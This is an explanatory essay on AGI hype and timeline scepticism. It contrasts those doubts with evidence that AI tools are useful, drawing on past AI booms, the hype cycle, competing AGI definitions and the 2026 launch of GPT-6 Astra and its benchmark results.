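# AGI hype, doubts about timelines, and evidence that AI tools are useful

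## What is claimed, what is doubted and what counts as useful

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match or exceed people across most cognitive work. Several companies have made it their goal, and some of their leaders say that it is close or already here. Many researchers, and many people who use AI at work, doubt this. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI capability, will arrive. Timeline scepticism is doubt that AGI will come as soon as its promoters say. Whether AGI will arrive soon and whether today's AI tools do useful work are separate questions, though in public debate people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

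The computer scientist Andrew Ng, founding lead of the research group Google Brain, separates the usefulness of AI tools from the question of when AGI will arrive. He writes software with coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks of many steps with little supervision. In a June 2026 interview, *The Future of AI Agents with Andrew Ng* (2026), he described using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, often from his phone, and said that coding agents had taken off faster than he would have guessed. Less than four months earlier, he had told the magazine Fast Company that AGI was "many decades away", as PYMNTS reported in *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026). By AGI he meant AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, from learning to drive a truck to writing a PhD thesis. The two statements are consistent, because an agent can speed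 up his programming now whether or not any machine ever meets that standard.

### Three claims that debates run together

People who argue about AI tend to mix up three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that a tool is useful for a given task now, that AGI will arrive by a given date, and that AI will transform the economy by a given date. Researchers can test whether a tool is useful by giving it to some workers but not others and comparing the results. A date for AGI is a forecast that no experiment run today can settle. Economic change depends on both the technology and its diffusion into everyday use, which usually lags behind invention because firms have to buy the technology, learn to use it and reorganise around it.

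AI tools can be very useful even to someone who expects no upheaval from them. *5 Months Building With AI* (Stryker, 2026) describes how a product design engineer with little software experience left his job and produced more than 300,000 lines of code with AI agents in five months. He now sells the resulting engineering calculator, so he has a reason to present the work as a success. Yet he also argues that AI will not take most jobs. The agents handled the website, login and payments well, but they constantly went wrong in the novel core of the program. Every day he had to stop one from adding complexity instead of looking for the cause of a bug.

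Large economic effects could also come before AGI. OpenAI, whose stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, writes in its charter that it expects AI to have broad social impact before AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes a recurring survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's experts give 2050 as their median year for AGI, if it comes this century, but think AI's most likely level of impact by 2040 is that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity.

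One can also expect dramatic progress in the laboratory but slower change outside it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) takes seriously the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves. He still argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he expects future jobs to be radically different.

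Even if Ng is right that AGI is decades off, a programmer whose agent fixed a bug this morning still has the fix. And if AGI arrived next year, that would not show that an AI office assistant bought two years ago had ever saved its buyer any time.

### Useful for what, and for whom

Evidence that an AI tool is useful must show that it saves time or money, or improves results, for specific people on specific tasks. The claim that "AI is useful" is too vague to test because usefulness varies by task, as it did within Stryker's program. In *Andrew Ng on winning the AI race*, a conversation with Masters of Scale, Ng said that, as a rough guide, AI does best on tasks close to pure text processing, provided it can get the same information a person would need. Images and voice make the work harder.

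How useful AI tools appear also depends on which stage of the work is measured. The software engineer Alex Ewerlöf adopted AI coding tools early and builds products on language models. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, agrees that AI has made creating code much cheaper, but maintains that engineers cannot hand over the understanding they need to own what they ship. A study that timed only the writing of code would show a large gain but leave out the work of understanding it.

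Speeding up one task does not speed up the whole organisation by the same amount. In the June interview Ng gave the example of a product that takes three months to build and then waits a week for legal approval. The week hardly matters at that pace, but if agents cut the building time to a day, it becomes most of the schedule. Building is then about 90 times faster, while the total time to release falls from roughly 98 days to 8, a twelvefold gain. Ng expects the same pattern across whole companies. Small projects that staff start on their own bring incremental gains, and larger gains come when managers redesign a process from end to end, as with a bank loan that customers can get approved in ten minutes. A tool can therefore be very useful for its task without much changing a company's accounts or a country's.

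### Three definitions of AGI

A date for AGI means little without a definition of the term. AGI has no agreed definition, no independent test and no regulator to certify it, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out when the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia declared that AGI had arrived. Three definitions set very different standards. The first is in OpenAI's charter. The second is the popular idea of a machine with all human cognitive abilities, which the AI researcher Toby Walsh applied to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). LEAP wrote the third for its forecasters, who need something they can assign a probability to.

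| | OpenAI's charter | All human cognitive abilities | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required performance | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Matches people across the whole range of cognition | Outperforms professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human yardstick | "Humans", with no further detail | Varies: any person, or a well-educated adult | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance |
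| Physical work | No exclusion in the wording | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Limit on cost | None | None | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
| On the market? | Not necessary | Not necessary | Necessary |

The problem with the charter's version is the terms "most" and "economically valuable". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, all of which change. People may soon earn nothing for a task that machines do almost for free, so the standard can change as the machines improve.

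A definition that requires matching all human abilities is stricter, because a single gap is enough to fail it. Walsh said he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has used the slightly softer wording "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that even this definition is not truly general, because it uses humans as the measure and seems to leave out physical abilities such as walking.

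Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, scored AI models against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, following a long-established theory of human intelligence, and adapted tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning from new experience. Astra has since superseded GPT-5, so the total is out of date, but GPT-5's results show that a model can be excellent at things people pay for and still be little more than halfway to AGI on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures "human-level AI" and does not directly predict automation. *Definitional alignment before capability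 alignment* (2026) points out that the definition does not settle whether a system need only perform well when prompted or must also act on its own.

LEAP's definition is the most exact of the three and the only one that sets a cost limit. If a day of an accountant's work costs $400, the system may cost up to $2,000 to do the same work. The definition sets a high bar for breadth, because the system must succeed in every mainly non-physical occupation, not just most of them. LEAP asks forecasters whether more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so it doesn't have to run the test itself.

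Forecasters who define AGI differently could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. For example, a system might work unsupervised and beat strong professionals at nearly all office work, but cost ten times their wages and keep nothing it learns from one day to the next. Someone using OpenAI's charter could reasonably call it AGI if office work makes up most economically valuable work. It would fail LEAP's test on cost and Hendrycks and colleagues' test on memory.

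### Hype and the hype cycle

Hype consists of claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence and attract attention, money or support. Ng (2026) argues in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that "AGI" has become a term of hype. In his account, the public takes it to mean a machine that can do most or all knowledge work, while businesses that promise it within a few quarters usually use a much lower bar. He argues that this mismatch misleads teenagers, who avoid certain subjects because they think AGI will make those subjects pointless, and chief executives deciding which projects to fund. He proposes a test in which a judge designs several days of remote work that the system has not seen before, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

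Hype is a gap between claims and evidence, so a technology can be both hyped and valuable. Ng told Masters of Scale that marketers had put the label "agentic" on everything in sight, but that the real value of such systems was still growing rapidly.

The best-known picture of how hype rises and falls comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Software Engineering, 2025* (2025) divides the path into five phases:

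- Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking. At this stage, Gartner notes elsewhere, there are often no usable products.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: use increases, but there is still more hype than proof.
- Trough of Disillusionment: the excitement wears off, and early adopters report poor performance and low returns.
- Slope of Enlightenment: early adopters see some benefits, and others learn how to fit the technology to their organisations.
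- Plateau of Productivity: more users see real benefits, and the technology goes mainstream.

Gartner says that technologies usually take three to five years to move through its hype cycle, and that some drop out on the way. The chart's vertical axis measures expectations, so a technology falls into the trough when people expect less of it than before, even if it is no worse or is improving. Rising use does not show that a tool has proved useful, since use also rises at the peak. AGI and coding agents may be at different points on the curve, and disappointment with one can affect opinion of the other.

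### Who counts as a practitioner

Both sides appeal to practitioners, meaning people who build AI systems and people who use them in skilled work. Builders know how the models are trained and where the methods fall short, while users know whether the output is good enough for real work. Ewerlöf and Stryker write mainly from the user's side, and Ng has long experience of both building and using AI systems.

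Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said on a podcast in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away and that the industry was overselling its agents, whose work he called "slop" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer and compared their effect on the profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) opens with this reversal as a sign of how suddenly the mood had changed. However, the December remarks Wiblin quotes are all about programming and include no new date for AGI.

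### Four positions

Karpathy's case shows that a person can change their mind about the tools without saying anything new about the timeline. Combining answers to the two questions gives four possible positions, each held by a different kind of person.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks highly of the tools. At Astra's launch he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Complex Machinery, a newsletter on risk and AI, takes the opposite view on both points in *It's just a tool* (2026). It treats the enthusiasts' idea of AI as a far-off possibility or a moving goalpost, and considers it increasingly unlikely that generative AI will bring widespread positive returns. The view with the fewest examples is that AGI is near or here but the tools are still of little use. *AGI Has Arrived, But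 It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, comes closest, though "barely competent" is milder than "useless".

| | AGI soon or already here | AGI not soon |
|---|---|---|
| Useful now | Leaders of AI companies, such as Brockman | Practitioners who rely on the tools but hold AGI to a strict standard, such as Ng |
| Of little use now | Analysts who accept that AGI has arrived but find it weak, as in the Forrester piece | Critics who see a modest technology under an inflated movement, as in Complex Machinery |

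Doubts about AGI timelines could be a reason to lower our estimate of how useful AI tools are. The same companies often promote both the tools and the timelines, and a seller who exaggerates about one may exaggerate about the other. But a buyer can test a tool directly instead of relying on the seller's claims.

Agents that finish a day's programming unaided may ease some doubts about timelines, since we would expect to see them on the way to AGI. But Wiblin points out that programming is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check automatically whether code works and developers can train a model on the result. Success at programming may be a poor guide to when AI will master the many kinds of work that can't be checked this way.

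## Earlier AI booms and what they left behind

Researchers coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to win funding for a summer workshop. Within five years, one leading figure was forecasting machines that could do every job in an organisation. Since then the field has gone through at least one deep "AI winter", a period when disappointed backers withdraw their funding. Yet much of the technology from the failed booms found practical uses, often under another name.

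### The perceptron and the forecasts of the 1960s

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was developing at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Five days later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself".

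Three months after the publicity, Rosenblatt wrote in the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1958) that the perceptron "now exists only in concept". In his design, light sensors send signals through random connections to "association units", which drive a response of 1 or 0. The units that drive the response then gain strength, so a machine that answers 1 to a square should tend to answer 1 to squares again. The Navy had been paying for the project since July 1957, and it produced the Mark I, a room-size grid of 400 sensors that sorted images.

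In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that a simple perceptron cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A perceptron adds up its inputs and checks whether the total passes a threshold, so if each input is enough alone, both together are too. According to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), which compares the 1980s AI boom with today's, researchers then largely abandoned the approach. Networks with more layers do not have this limit, and today's AI models descend from them.

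Other pioneers expected to reach general intelligence by programming explicit rules of logic. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes the forecast in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. No machine had come close to this by 1985. Minsky wrote in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

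Early AI researchers needed large, expensive computers and had almost nothing to sell, so the field depended, Haigh argues, on persuading a few rich sponsors that spectacular success was near. The main sponsor was ARPA, the US defence research agency, which reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Funding could disappear quickly, as it did for American work on machine translation after a scientific panel published a damning review in 1966.

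### The Lighthill report and a disputed winter

Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI research. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) drew on two months of reading and conversations. Lighthill found respectable work in automation and in computer models of the brain, though much less than researchers had hoped. He was harsher about attempts to link the two by building robots.

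Lighthill blamed much of the failure on the "combinatorial explosion". A program that has ten options at every step faces ten billion possible sequences after ten steps, so faster computers help little. He found that programs succeeded only when programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about one problem. He also noted that respected scientists were still writing to him in 1972 with predictions of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines that exceeded human intelligence by 2000, neither of which arrived on time.

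British funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade after the Lighthill report, though it is debatable how much the report deserved that influence. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, complained in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. Haigh argues that the Science Research Council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh.

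Haigh also rejects the common view that the years from 1974 to 1980 were a first AI winter. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, which shows that the AI community as a whole was growing. Membership does not measure research funding, however, and the best-funded American laboratories may have suffered, partly because Congress had barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose.

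### Expert systems: a useful technology that lost its name

An expert system applies hand-written rules to a narrow problem that would otherwise need a specialist. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, turned their answers into rules and tested them on sample cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist for a correction. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the method's best-known promoter, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

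The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers could combine tens of thousands of parts, and XCON worked out which combinations would make a complete, working machine. It went into use in 1981, and its first release had 480 rules. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports Digital's boast that XCON and a related system together saved more than $40 million.

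These were the company's own figures, and nobody ran a controlled trial. But they concern a specific tool, task and buyer, which makes them much better evidence of usefulness than anything Simon or Rosenblatt could offer. They were weak evidence for the industry as a whole, because for several years XCON was the only commercial expert system other companies could use as an example. Senator cites estimates that firms invested around $1 billion in the technology in 1985 alone.

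Most buyers could not repeat Digital's success. Expert systems need their rules updated as parts and prices change, and by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Even at $200,000 each per year, a high estimate, they would have cost about $12 million, well below the savings Digital claimed. A smaller firm with less to save would have struggled to justify such a team, particularly when AI specialists were scarce and expensive.

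The systems had technical faults too. They became unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, lacked common sense and could not learn. Senator adds that many addressed only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illness, for example, did little for doctors' overall productivity because diagnosis takes up a small part of their day.

The computer scientist James Hendler, writing in 2008, gave a different explanation for the winter that followed. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises his account as three causes that came together:

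- US government funding had fallen in the 1970s, and the effect took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course.
- AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, which were succeeding in industry, and turned to topics where they had made less progress.
- Cheap general-purpose computers upset a field that had organised itself around expensive specialised machines.

Conference records give Hendler's second point some support. Senator counted paper titles at the field's main research conference and at its sister applications conference, which from 1989 accepted only systems already in use. Expert systems disappeared from the titles at the research conference, but at the applications conference "expert" still appeared in 8 of 21 titles in 1991 and 5 of 16 in 1994. Titles are a crude measure, but they suggest that researchers lost interest before users did.

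Much of the technology became ordinary software. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, and one rule-building tool, CLIPS, entered the public domain and spread through industry and government. After the crash, vendors kept selling practical AI but dropped the label, according to *AI By Any Other Name*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. When veterans of the field met at the Computer History Museum (2020), one recalled that authors had stopped discussing expert systems because "everybody does it".

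In Hendler's account, the specialist companies that sold empty "shells" for customers to fill with rules have all disappeared, while the firms that sold relational databases, another bold idea from the same period, thrived. Expert systems worked best for large buyers with stable, well-defined problems, but investors had paid for something far more general.

### The Fifth Generation and the winter of the late 1980s

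Fear of Japanese competition drew Western governments into the boom. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government funded something like a space shuttle programme for knowledge systems. Britain and Europe started their own programmes. In 1983 DARPA, as ARPA was now called, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, with a self-driving military vehicle as one of its test cases.

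At a conference in 1984, when start-ups were multiplying and jobs were plentiful, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some were calling the "AI Winter". Autonomous vehicles would fail, Japan would give up, start-ups would collapse, and researchers would rename their projects to keep their grants. He thought it unlikely, but most of it happened. DARPA abandoned its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money to high-performance numerical work. The Japanese government ended its Fifth Generation project in 1992 after spending about $400 million and offered the software free to anyone, as Andrew Pollack reported in The New York Times that year.

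Despite the losses, DARPA's speech recognition research went well, and the driving research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a foundation for later autonomous cars. Researchers also made progress under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, while the term "artificial intelligence" became less common. By 2010, English-language books mentioned it less than a third as often as at its peak in the 1980s.

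### Radiologists and driverless cars

Parts of this history have repeated in the past decade. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Both periods have now passed, and hospitals still want radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025. AI had meanwhile become common in radiology, where US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools, about three-quarters of all the medical AI devices they had approved. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times (2025) that the Mayo Clinic used AI to sharpen images and flag suspicious findings, yet employed 55% more radiologists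 than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Expert-system builders had met a similar problem with medical diagnosis. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work instantly, each radiologist could still produce only about 1.6 times as much as before, because the other 64% of the work would remain. A hospital with a growing queue of scans could easily absorb that gain without cutting jobs.

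Executives set deadlines for driverless cars that their companies missed by years, though a working service eventually followed. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial ride services by 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

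Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. On 11 November California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. Driverless cars missed every one of the deadlines, but the technology did eventually work.

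### Sceptics who were wrong

Sceptics have made mistakes too. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked computer chess, noting that a ten-year-old had beaten one program. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, an MIT program. Dreyfus protested that he had only described the programs of the time. But he had also argued that strong players focus on promising positions in a way that a machine counting through moves could not match. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by counting through moves very quickly.

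In 1958, Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Success at chess led to much less than many had expected, because the winning methods had little relevance to other tasks.

Other sceptics went wrong by treating the limits of existing methods as permanent. Lighthill thought machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read millions of cheques a day. In a popular 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich used only two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, because none had had any success. Almost all of today's leading AI systems start training from such a network.

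### Does the hype cycle describe real technologies?

The AI boom of the 1980s seems to fit Gartner's curve well, but it is an easy test because it is a famous boom and bust chosen after the event. Menzies (2003) made the comparison in *21st-Century AI*, describing how conference attendance soared, start-ups multiplied on unrealistic expectations, and the field then fell into a trough. A useful model would have to predict, while expectations are still high, which technologies will recover and when.

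In 2010, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer found problems in the model's foundations. The curve combines a rise and fall in excitement with a gradual rise in maturity, but these are different quantities that need not share an axis or change over the same period. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) cites a 2016 research review by Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert among criticisms that the model is inaccurate and too simple, and notes that other scholars call it a "folk theory".

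In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany ran a more direct check by going through Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies since 2000. Of more than 200 technologies, he found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that then moved even roughly as the curve predicts. More than 50 appeared for only a single year. Gartner chooses what to include, so it may have dropped some technologies for editorial reasons rather than because they had failed. Even so, the charts show few technologies passing through all five phases.

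Neural networks do not fit a single hype cycle. They drew intense excitement in 1958, fell out of favour after 1969, attracted new interest in the 1980s and became the dominant approach in the 2010s. Someone drawing the curve in 1975 could not have known how long the trough would last.

In its 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, Gartner moved generative AI into the Trough of Disillusionment and put AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations. In January 2026 its analyst John-David Lovelock said that AI would be in the trough throughout the year, although the firm forecast about $2.5 trillion of AI spending. Senator, writing at about the same time as the 2025 chart, judged that generative AI was still approaching the peak. The curve tracks expectations, so neither placement shows how well the models work or how near AGI is.

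### What the record of predictions can show

For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and recent predictions closely resembled those that had already failed.

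If forecasters in 1960 and 2010 both tend to say "about 20 years", their dates probably depend little on actual progress, so an individual's confident date deserves less weight. The latest dates could still be right, because a 20-year forecast made in 2010 runs until 2030. The collection also overrepresents people with striking dates, who are more likely to publish a forecast than people who have no idea. It ends in 2012, before deep learning transformed the field.

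Counting past booms provides even less evidence. If we treat the enthusiasm of the 1960s and the expert-systems boom as two independent trials that both failed to produce AGI, we can estimate the chance that the next trial also fails with Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples. It gives (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), or 3/4. A third failure would raise this only to 4/5. The formula assumes that we knew nothing beforehand and that the trials are alike, and the second assumption is hard to defend because computers, methods and budgets have changed so much.

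The record also looks much better if it includes ambitious promises about computers in general, rather than only promises of human-level AI. Haigh observes that over-optimistic forecasts from the same era about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing were eventually met and exceeded. Past failures are also limited as evidence, because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so every earlier forecast of it would have failed whether it is now two years away or two hundred.

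People who think this boom is different point first to money. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that AI in the last century was mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely applied outside the laboratory, whereas today's is commercial, funded by investors and widely applied. Senator compares $1 billion in 1985 with $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, more than 80 times as much after inflation. Revenue is better evidence than investment, which reflects what investors hope for. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. The companies that sold expert systems had no comparable revenue.

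The second difference is that outsiders can now measure what the systems do. SHRDLU, the most admired program of the early 1970s, answered questions in English about a table of toy blocks. Its author, Terry Winograd, later said that he had scripted its famous dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with the blocks. Today millions of people can try a model for themselves, and researchers can run successive models on the same tests, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

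These differences make it unlikely that current AI will prove to be an empty demonstration, but they are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. XCON also had a paying user and a measurable result, and it did not lead to general intelligence. Investors can also lose money in a crash even when the technology is useful. Senator's example of a justified boom is the internet, which transformed the world, but only after painful setbacks when the hype of the late 1990s collapsed.

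## Company announcements that AGI is near or here

Executives at AI companies can see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders cannot, but they also stand to gain when investors and customers believe that AGI is close. It therefore matters what evidence they give for their announcements and whether they would have made them even if AGI were not close. For example, around the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Nvidia played down AGI and then, within a few days, announced that it had arrived.

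### The launch of GPT-6 Astra, day by day

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was already near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese account of the interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He added that he was perhaps too confident about the company's progress and the models it was about to release.

On Nvidia's quarterly call with investors on 26 August, an analyst noted that OpenAI had talked of reaching AGI by the end of the year and asked how that would affect demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that demand would grow even faster. According to the transcript of NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said that for many tasks "we've already achieved AGI", but he called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it more important that AI was doing useful work, that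 companies could sell its output at a profit, and that more computing power would bring more profit.

Nvidia sells that computing power. On the same call, its finance chief said the company had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs, and that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Nvidia estimates that it could earn $25 billion in revenue per gigawatt from one recent generation of its equipment and $40 billion from the next. At those rates, OpenAI's commitments would bring Nvidia roughly $300 billion to $480 billion.

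Altman then also played down the term, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on the podcast *Sources*, Information Age reported. *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*, a summary by the news aggregator AInauten, dates the remark to a few days before the launch.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He also said "I think we're there", according to the Washington Post (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). But Axios reported that he spoke only for himself and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted (Fortune, 2026).

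The headlines left out most of these qualifications. Axios put "Welcome to the AGI era" in its headline and attributed it to OpenAI, and VentureBeat used the same phrase. OpenAI had not formally announced AGI, but the coverage gave it the publicity of such an announcement.

OpenAI's pitch to businesses was much more concrete. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, suggested that the more immediate news for companies was Astra's ability to use browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. OpenAI promised business customers "more useful work for every dollar", with fewer retries and less rework.

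On 6 September Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". He pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would soon come online (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such claim of the year. In March he had cited the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, and claimed that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* commented that both times he seemed to be trying to sell more chips.

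Eleven days after calling AGI milestones senseless, Huang announced that one had been reached. He may have meant both statements, since Astra came out in between and he had already said that AI had reached AGI for many tasks. But both times he linked AI's progress to the need for more Nvidia hardware. He would have had the same reason to promote that hardware even if Astra had fallen well short of AGI, so his announcement is weak evidence that AGI has arrived.

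### What the test results showed

OpenAI had much better evidence that Astra was a major advance. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark; 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test; and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Brockman announced that ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated", meaning scores are so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between the best models.

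ARC-AGI-3 bears most directly on the AGI claim, because the ARC Prize Foundation built it to measure the remaining gap between AI and human learning. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The test also counts the player's actions to measure how much experience the player needed to learn the game. Five months before Astra's launch, the foundation published its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* and commented, "We do not yet have AGI".

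ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra's score depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. A second setup used OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. With that setup, Astra reached 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

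ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, and Astra fell well short of that. But the higher score is also fair, because human players also carry their reasoning from one move to the next, and a customer would use Astra with OpenAI's memory features on.

The foundation set its human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. The result supported OpenAI's prediction and went against a sceptical one from the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

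ARC Prize nevertheless wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the test, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity.

Toby Walsh, the AI researcher who expected Astra to fail at things an eight-year-old can do, similarly told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, which are only part of human intelligence, and that there would probably never be a single test for AGI. Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation specialist, objected that the publicity moved "far too quickly" from results on particular tests to talk of an AGI era. She also criticised another of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", because it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

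Walsh predicts gaps in Astra's abilities, which people can look for, while Johnson argues that no definition is stable enough to judge Brockman's claim against. If she is right, the claim is unproven but can't be disproven either.

OpenAI also reported results closer to its charter's standard of economically valuable work. Its *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* lists state-of-the-art scores on several tests of computer tasks from different professions. "State of the art" means better than other models, but not necessarily better than people. In OpenAI's demonstrations, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game, and OpenAI says it can draft a tax return from a wage statement. Axios cautioned that it was still unclear how well Astra could do such advanced work in practice without critical errors.

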